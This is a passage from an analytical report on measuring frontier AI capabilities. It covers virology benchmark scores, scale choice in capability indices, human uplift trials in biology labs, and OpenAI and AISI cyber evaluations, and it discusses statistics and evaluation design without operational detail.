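Anthropic had already called the VCT saturated in May 2025 because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the expert average. People usually call a test saturated when models score so close to perfect that it can't measure further improvement. Opus 4 was far from a perfect score, and two later Claude models scored 47.7% and 57.4%, so the test could still distinguish better models from worse ones.

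The test was saturated only for reaching a verdict, because it can't be used to clear a model that scores above the expert average. Scores above that average still matter a great deal for measuring how fast the models are improving.

Developers tend to drop tests that no longer help them decide. In February 2026, Anthropic left out evaluations that had saturated during the testing of Opus 4.5, and described its automated tests for the next threshold as largely saturated. It was still using the VCT as a test for CB-1 in June 2026. If Anthropic had retired the VCT in May 2025, the public would not have the later Claude scores in the table.

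A series can also end because the test changes. SecureBio released a second edition of the VCT in July 2026, with 279 questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the 107 questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. Of the 13 open-weight models Reflection compared, GLM-5.2 did best with 56.4%, and Reflection's own Beam scored 52%. These scores don't belong in the same series as the similar ones for Mythos Preview and Astra, because the questions are different and the models didn't have to interpret images.

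The choice of test can even change which model scores highest. In Reflection's comparison, Beam ranked first on a test about human pathogens, tied for third on the VCT, and ranked eighth on World-Class Biology and eleventh at designing DNA fragments.

### A general index and its bend in 2024

A single test covers only a limited range of ability, because the weakest models all score near zero and the strongest eventually approach the top. Epoch AI tries to get around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines about 50 benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing people who took different tests. The model is

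score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the published scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on mostly different benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in the ECI and three other measures. One was the time horizon calculated by METR, a research organization. It measures how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. The others were an index of mathematics tests and one based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the rest.

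Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. In a separate analysis, Epoch dated the speedup in the ECI to April 2024 and found that the best score grew about 90% faster afterward.

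Release schedules could create a false appearance of acceleration, since a company that splits one improvement into ten releases seems to make progress more often. Epoch therefore repeated the analysis with scores spread evenly over the days between releases, and its main conclusions held. But WeirdML showed no acceleration, and the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, so companies can train models on them more easily. Epoch warned that progress in other fields may not have accelerated in the same way.

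The ECI therefore offers little support for a jump in mid-2025. Its bend came about a year before the two verdicts and may not apply to biology. SecureBio points out that models overtook virologists on the VCT before the first reasoning models appeared in fall 2024.

### No ruler for capability

All these comparisons of pace depend on a ten-point gain meaning the same thing anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI justifies this assumption. Saying that one improvement was bigger than another, or that progress is speeding up, requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Degrees Celsius form such a scale, but test scores generally don't. If one student gets six out of ten in mathematics and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't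 mean she is 50% better.

Another essay, *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, similarly criticizes people who plot scores over time and then calculate speedups and turning points from the plot.

The ECI has the same problem, even though its formula looks precise. For a benchmark with α = 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. These distances come from the logistic curve σ, which Epoch adopted because it is the usual choice. Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently. He also found that replacing each model's ECI score with its rank gives a similar-looking graph, with a correlation of about 0.97.

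A researcher could try to fix this by building a set of questions that all separate strong and weak models equally sharply. Steps of equal size would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. Lewis accepts that this would be a real interval scale, but only of how well models answer questions. How that translates into the ability to do biology or mathematics would still be unknown.

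Lewis gives a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Counted in minutes, that increase was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, which is unusually good for one release. Anthropic's staff didn't notice a historic leap. When the company surveyed 16 of them about AI research work, none rated the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

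### The same four scores on four scales

The VCT scores can be re-plotted in the same way. The next table covers four Claude models and omits Opus 4.6, which scored almost the same as Opus 4.5. For a VCT score p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale that the logistic curve implies. The next column, p^(1/6), estimates how often the model judges a single statement correctly, assuming that every question has six independent statements. The last column, p^5, gives the chance of getting five questions in a row right, assuming they are equally hard and independent.

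| Model | VCT score | Log-odds | Accuracy per statement | Five questions in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | −0.68 | 83.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.7% | −0.42 | 85.7% | 0.99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | −0.09 | 88.4% | 2.47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | +0.30 | 91.2% | 6.23% |
| Last gain divided by first gain | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

Measured per statement, the three gains are nearly equal, so a graph with the models evenly spaced would be close to a straight line. The chance of five correct answers in a row curves steeply upward, and its last gain is almost seven times its first. The columns all describe the same models, and all four scales put them in the same order.

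Switching from percentages to log-odds makes little difference here, because the logistic curve is almost straight between 30% and 60%. It would make a large difference near 100%. A gain from 45% to 54% adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while a gain from 90% to 99% adds 2.4. If VCT scores keep rising, a graph of percentages will eventually flatten out while a graph of log-odds might not, so people could use the same scores to argue either that progress has stalled or that it has continued as before.

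SecureBio's comparison of models with experts gives another scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored 75% of the virologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81% and o3 94%. The step from Gemini to o3 is about one and a half times as large as the step from Claude to Gemini in VCT points, but more than twice as large in percentiles. Because o3 is already at 94, later models can gain at most six percentile points, however much they improve.

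Which of these scales is right depends on the task. A researcher with one failed experiment cares about the chance of one good answer. Someone whose project will fail unless they solve five separate problems cares about the last column, for the same reason that small gains in reliability matter so much in a long chain of steps.

### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale can make the gap between any two adjacent models larger or smaller by any amount while keeping the models in the same order. Only some statements about the VCT hold on every such scale.

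| Statement about VCT scores | Does it hold on every scale that keeps the order? |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Sonnet 4 scored lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the expert average | Yes |
| The gain from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview was larger than the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Yes, because the larger gain includes the smaller one |
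| The gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 | No |
| o3 was twice as good as the average virologist | No |
| Progress accelerated, slowed down or came suddenly | No |

So whether progress looks sudden or gradual depends on the scale. Someone who objects that a verdict made smooth progress look like a jump is relying on percentages or some other scale, as is someone who believes in the jump. The apparent slowdown in VCT scores between April and November 2025 also depends on the scale. The four-point gain in that period could matter more than the ten-point gains before and after it if it made the difference between advice that usually fails and advice that usually works.

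A weaker form of the objection to verdicts still holds. By the spring of 2025, several models with no special safeguards had beaten the experts on the VCT, and rescaling the scores doesn't change that. Opus 4 was only the latest to do so. The change of label therefore didn't mark the point at which models overtook virologists on this test, whether or not it reflected a large improvement.

Lewis doesn't rule out comparing the sizes of gaps either. People can sometimes rank gaps by size without a proper unit. Most would agree, for example, that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. The outside testers who found Opus 4 qualitatively different from earlier models were making a legitimate judgment of this kind, though a percentage can't confirm it.

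### When several series bend together

Bends that appear at the same time in several unrelated tests are harder to attribute to the choice of scale. A change of scale can straighten a bend in one series, but only by stretching or squeezing the scores at which it occurs. If three unrelated tests all bent in the same month, at scores of 20%, 45% and 70%, each would need a correction at a different place on its scale, and all three corrections would have to line up on the same date by coincidence. A real change in the models would be a simpler explanation. The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index seem to be such a case, since growth in all three sped up at around the time that reasoning models arrived.

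Lewis answers that these measures aren't independent. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. In Epoch's data, the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The factor α should correct for that, but only if scores on every benchmark follow exactly the same S-shaped curve. Otherwise, some of the change in the tests can appear as a change in measured capability.

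METR's time horizon also combines two kinds of tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter are single short actions in software work, and most of the rest are long tasks that require many such actions in a row. A small improvement on single actions produces a large improvement on the long tasks, so steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved from the first group to the second. Lewis finds the bend at about that point, when models were completing a quarter of the tasks. On his account, the two measures agree because researchers started giving reasoning tests to reasoning models at about the same time.

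He calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. WeirdML, the series without a bend, fits his explanation because it is a single test that separates models less sharply. It also fits Epoch's explanation that companies haven't trained their models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Running every major model since 2023 on one fixed set of questions, such as the original VCT, would avoid the need to join scores from different tests. A bend could still come from the mix of easy and hard questions, but not from newer questions replacing older ones.

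In biology, the score trends didn't all change together when Anthropic activated ASL-3. Opus 4 gained a lot on long, multi-step work but little or nothing on short questions, including the VCT. The tests aren't fully independent, since SecureBio and Deloitte each worked on several of them, but shared methods would tend to make the results agree rather than diverge.

Lewis recommends arguing, where possible, about specific outcomes in their own units, such as money for economic effects, instead of about capability in general. For biological misuse, one such measure is the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help. A rise of ten percentage points in that share always means that ten more novices in every hundred succeed, whether the rise is from 5% to 15% or from 60% to 70%.

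## Trials with human participants

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help, but the VCT and most other benchmarks test a model alone. An uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet, comes closer to measuring what the thresholds describe.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (4.16×, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a benchmark score can overstate how well a novice would do with a model.

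Trials like this are rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one by Anthropic (the acquisition trial of the Claude 4 models) and none by six other developers.

### Early studies and small pilots

In 2023, the research institute RAND ran an early study in which participants planned biological attacks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no statistically significant difference between plans made with language models and plans made with the internet alone. The participants used public models, which refused some of their requests.

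OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

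Models had improved a great deal since 2023, so Anthropic regards its 2025 acquisition trial as an important update to RAND's result. But the absence of refusals, the different participants and the new rubric could also have contributed to the larger effect.

In 2024, Anthropic also ran a small pilot in a real laboratory. Eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help. The pilot was also too small to detect even a large effect. If the groups had four people each, four successes with Claude against one without would still not have been statistically significant. Anthropic took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had suggested.

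Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a similar pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular peptide, with or without OpenAI's o1 model. The two groups' results did not differ significantly.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, just after Anthropic activated ASL-3. The research group Active Site ran the trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The funders, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but didn't control it.

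Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, so participants had to find their own protocols and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

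The researchers decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that someone who fails any of the three would not manage to construct a virus.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio (95% interval) |
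|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

On the main measure, the group with models did slightly worse, but the percentages represent four successes in that group and five in the other. Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. Every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect.

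Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So it can't show that the models were useless to novices, although it makes a very large effect unlikely.

### Two impressions of the same experiment

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any positive effect.

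The same approach gives 1.32× for the three core tasks, where the raw count gives 0.79×. The estimate is higher because the statistical model also uses results from the other tasks, and the group with AI models did better on most of them. That is a reasonable way to use sparse data, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and its interval still includes a modest harm and a large benefit.

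The trial doesn't establish that models gave novices no help, or that they made novices 42% more successful. A reader may conclude the first from seeing only 5.2% against 6.6%, or the second from seeing only 1.42×.

The group with models had a more consistent advantage in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. These 21 results aren't independent, because a person who gets stuck early also misses every later step. A further analysis that accounts for this puts the probability that models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

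Counting successes also requires a cutoff, and moving it can change which group does better. In molecular cloning, participants had to assemble two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. If one plasmid with up to ten mutations is enough, the group with models has the higher success rate, 28.6% to 23.7%. If both plasmids have to be flawless, the internet group does better, 18.4% to 15.6%.

After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the concentration required for success in virus production to a fifth of the original, because they had given participants too little DNA to realistically reach the original cutoff. They made the change before learning which group each participant belonged to, so they couldn't have chosen the new cutoff to favor either group. Still, the success rates for this task, and perhaps for the core sequence, would have been lower under the original cutoff.

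Whether the cell culture result is statistically significant depends on whom the analysis includes. Among all participants, the group with models did better, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). The estimated ratio is almost the same in both analyses, at 1.25 and 1.28.

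Which task shows the larger effect depends on whether the effect is expressed as a difference or a ratio. Models added 13.6 percentage points in cell culture and 3.8 in RNA quantification, but the ratio was larger for RNA quantification (1.58 against 1.25) because a low starting rate leaves more room for a large ratio.

The 1.42× also can't be compared directly with the 2.8× that Anthropic had treated as the limit of acceptable risk, because Anthropic derived that limit for a whole attack. If a model multiplied the chance of success on each of three independent tasks by 1.42, the chance of succeeding at all three would rise by a factor of almost 2.9.

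### What the trial did to risk estimates

The result surprised people who had expected models to help more. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk. He also considers the trial useful because it showed how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

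The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a finding of 5× uplift in a future repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently didn't expect the danger to rise in proportion to uplift. Their risk estimates also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

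### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

When the trial ran, o3 already outscored nearly all the virologists on the VCT, and participants could use it. Participants may have done poorly because laboratory work requires physical skills that text can't teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Novices may also not have known how to use the models well. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. But participants who used the models more didn't do significantly better at cell culture.

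The pattern across tasks suggests another explanation, which is that the models gave poor advice. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. Molecular cloning also requires people to analyze DNA sequences and choose the right fragments, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies. Participants with models submitted their first orders sooner, but they weren't noticeably quicker to order the correct materials.

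In a study for SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, including the right fragments and assembly method where a 2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

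If bad advice was the main obstacle in cloning, better models could raise the completion rate quickly. If everyone with a model had succeeded at cell culture and cloning, and virus production had gone as it did, the share who completed all three core tasks would have risen from 5.2% to 18.2%. But novices may not follow better advice correctly, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still working from transcripts of the 2025 trial rather than a new trial.

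### Anthropic's 2026 virology trial

Anthropic's system card trials are smaller but more frequent. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the trial it used for Opus 4.5, in which biologists with PhDs write a protocol for reconstructing a virus and graders count the critical failures.

| Model | Participants | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 16 hours over 4 days | 5.6 |
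| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 hours over 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 |

The scores worsen from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, then improve with Mythos Preview. The apparent decline may come from the shorter period, the different participants or chance. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet, but claims only that they were better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also says the Mythos Preview group used a helpful-only model but doesn't say whether the Opus 4.6 group did, so refusals could account for part of the gap between these two groups.

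In five further runs, Mythos Preview wrote the protocol on its own and averaged 4.0 critical failures, about as many as the biologists who used it. Nobody produced a protocol without critical failures.

Anthropic had also changed its threshold for a notable result. When it tested Opus 4.5, the threshold was anything below 4.5, which Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have met. But by the time it tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic was using the trial as evidence about known weapons and considered a result notable only below 1.8. The stricter threshold makes sense for a procedure that a single failure would ruin, but someone who followed only passes and fails would have missed the improvement.

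The attack-planning trial for Mythos Preview, in which ten biologists took part, used an even cruder rule. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if just one plan was both credible and greatly improved by the model. The chance of meeting such a rule rises with the number of participants. If each participant had a 5% chance of producing such a plan, ten people would produce at least one 40% of the time, and thirty would do so 79% of the time.

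### Can the trials form a series?

Researchers would have to repeat the same trial with successive models to show whether uplift grew gradually or jumped, but so far nearly everything has changed from one trial to the next.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's planning study | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written tasks on creating a threat | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic's laboratory pilot, 2024 | 8 people | Basic laboratory procedures | A version of Claude |
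| Anthropic's acquisition trial, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Written acquisition plan | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks | Models from three companies |
| Anthropic's virology trial, 2026 | 6 to 12 per group | Written virus protocol | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |

The large laboratory trial can't supply a data point for any single model either, because participants could switch between models. OpenAI's models generated about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also became available partway through. The result applies to the models available in the summer of 2025 as a group, not to Opus 4 or any other model that received its own verdict.

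Group size is a further problem. Suppose that researchers give one group an older model and another group its successor, and compare the shares who succeed, p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The first row of the next table starts from roughly the success rate that the group with models achieved on all three core tasks in 2025, and the last row starts from roughly that group's success rate on cell culture.

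| Success with the older model | Success with the newer model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | About 2,200 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 69% | 79% | About 300 |

With 77 people per group, as in the 2025 trial, the success rate would have to rise from 5% to about 19% before researchers could reliably detect the change. Researchers running a series of such trials could therefore miss several real improvements in a row and then find a statistically significant one, which would look like a jump.

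Comparing two models in separate trials, each with its own internet-only control group, would take about four times as many people in total as testing both in one trial, because both control groups add uncertainty to the comparison.

Graded scores can require fewer people. If the newer model raises the average score by half a standard deviation, about 63 people per group are enough. A gain half that size would require about 250 per group. With groups of 10 and 12, as in the comparison of Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, researchers can reliably detect only gaps of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

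The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would cost about $55 million. The real figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed, but such a trial would need laboratory space for more than 4,000 novices.

Developers also often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the researchers were running their trial. METR therefore proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. If policymakers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants and give them each new model as it came out.

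Repeated trials could produce a series of comparable results if researchers kept the tasks and grading fixed and included the same older model in every round as a reference. Developers would have to keep that model available. Researchers would also need to record how much practice participants had with AI, because novices in 2027 may get more out of the same model than novices did in 2025.

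## Cyber verdicts compared with continuous measurements

AI progress in hacking is easier to measure than in biology. A model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, so researchers don't have to recruit novices or wait for cells to grow. They can test every model on the same network ten times, count the stages it completes, and estimate how long a human expert would need for the same work. A program can often confirm success by checking whether the model has retrieved hidden text.

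The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes continuous measurements in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. Outsiders can therefore compare OpenAI's cyber verdicts with results from a government body that doesn't sell AI models.

### OpenAI's cyber verdicts

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology but below High in cyber, where High means that a model removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden "flag". With 12 attempts at each challenge, the agent did slightly better than o3 and o4-mini at the college level and slightly worse at the high school and professional levels. None of the three models could complete either of OpenAI's two simulated network attacks unless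 OpenAI supplied part of the solution.

The label then stayed the same for more than six months while the models improved quickly. In September, OpenAI described GPT-5-Codex, a programming model, as stronger in cyber than its predecessors. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, OpenAI said it expected models to reach High "in the near future". It described the successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, as having "significantly stronger" cyber capabilities. All three stayed below High. Particle News, a news summary site, reports that OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could also complete Online Retailer, the harder of the two simulated attacks that no model had completed unaided in July.

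OpenAI gave its first High verdict in cyber to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again presents the verdict as a precaution, made without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI had set a minimum score on each of three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three. The tests leave out much of what a real attack requires, so OpenAI considered high scores necessary but not sufficient for High.

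GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on one of the three evaluations, the professional capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can consistently exploit known types of flaws in web applications, it scored 90% against GPT-5.2-Codex's 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High on consistency, the skill it associates with CVE-Bench. If CVE-Bench was the test GPT-5.2-Codex failed, the cutoff lay between 87% and 90%, and about three more successes were enough to change the verdict.

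The third test, Cyber Range, showed a larger gain. It consists of 15 simulated attacks, four of them new in February.

| Model | 11 older scenarios | 4 new scenarios | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 80% |

On the older scenarios alone, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 91%, compared with 82% for the November model. Adding the new scenarios widened the gap from nine points to 20. The new scenarios may separate strong models more clearly. OpenAI also saw real improvement in one of them, which earlier models had solved only when researchers gave them a key piece of information.

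A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would have about a 56% chance of passing, and one that succeeds in 20% would have about a 97% chance. A pass is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could rely on the model, and reliability matters for a threshold about attacks at scale.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and got more mixed results. The model succeeded on 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the general-purpose GPT-5.2 had reached 100%. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than both at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and about the same at avoiding detection. Irregular ran the older models with different software, so these comparisons are rough. GPT-5.3-Codex also completed none of Irregular's longer scenarios, and Irregular's *Model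 Evaluation* describes High as a "conservative deployment posture". The February verdict therefore exaggerated the change. The model was probably better than its predecessors at long attacks, but it was rated High because it reached the last of several cutoffs, after months of larger gains that had not changed the rating.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical. Critical means, roughly, that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By September 1, the company believed that Astra had reached this level, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). This was a finding, whereas the earlier verdicts, Anthropic's ASL-3 and OpenAI's High, were all precautions.

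OpenAI attributed the change to further evidence and evaluations, so the move from "cannot rule out" to "has crossed" in 25 days needn't mean that Astra improved in that time. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model a significant step up in cyber. ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test based on flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Because Astra got the maximum score on ExploitBench, that test can't measure any improvement in later models.

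### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI measures progress without a danger threshold, using short, self-contained hacking tasks and an estimate of how long each would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains that AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. AISI runs each model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this 80% horizon was 16 minutes.

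A common way to calculate such a horizon, which METR uses for software tasks, is to fit a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

p(t) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert t minutes, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 2^(−1.39/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is 38% of h. To estimate h and β well, researchers need tasks long enough for the model to fail often.

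AISI then fits an exponential trend to the horizons of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

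| Date | OpenAI's cyber verdict | AISI's cyber horizon |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High | Doubling every 8 months |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Doubling every 4.7 months |
| May 2026 | No model at Critical | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 above both trends |

AISI's calculation doesn't use OpenAI's verdicts, so they can't have created this acceleration. The table also includes growth that the verdicts hid. GPT-5.5 beat the trend by a wide margin, but OpenAI didn't rate a model Critical until September.

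How much the pace increased is less certain. If both doubling times describe growth since November 2024, the horizon would have doubled 1.5 times in the year to November 2025 and about 1.7 times more in the next three months. Growth that abrupt is possible, but the trend is based on few models, and the November estimate on even fewer, so part of the revision may reflect a poor first estimate. Leaving out any single model changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software horizon, which covers a related skill, doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period.

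The test was also nearly too easy for the newest models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI therefore can't tell how quickly their success would fall on longer tasks, and the upper ends of its estimates are very uncertain. It is confident that both models were above the trend but doesn't know whether they were a one-time break from it or the start of a faster one.

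AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the models comparable, but it probably understates the recent acceleration, because newer models gain more from having more tokens.

The acceleration is also relative to an exponential trend, so it depends on the choice of scale, as it would for any other score.

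### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

In April 2026, AISI announced that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so researchers can score partial progress.

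Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack in this test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps. The pass/fail success rate rose from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps completed rose by just over a third.

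Even the pass/fail difference is weak evidence of a jump. A model that finishes 10% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, so Opus 4.6 might have finished if AISI had tried more often. Comparing three successes in ten with none in ten gives a p-value of about 0.21, well short of statistical significance.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps also combines very different results. Three of its ten attempts reached all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's overall average. A few difficult steps may have blocked both models, with Mythos Preview able to get past them some of the time. If so, Mythos Preview improved modestly in how far it usually got and more in its chance of finishing, which matters more to an attacker who needs the whole attack to work.

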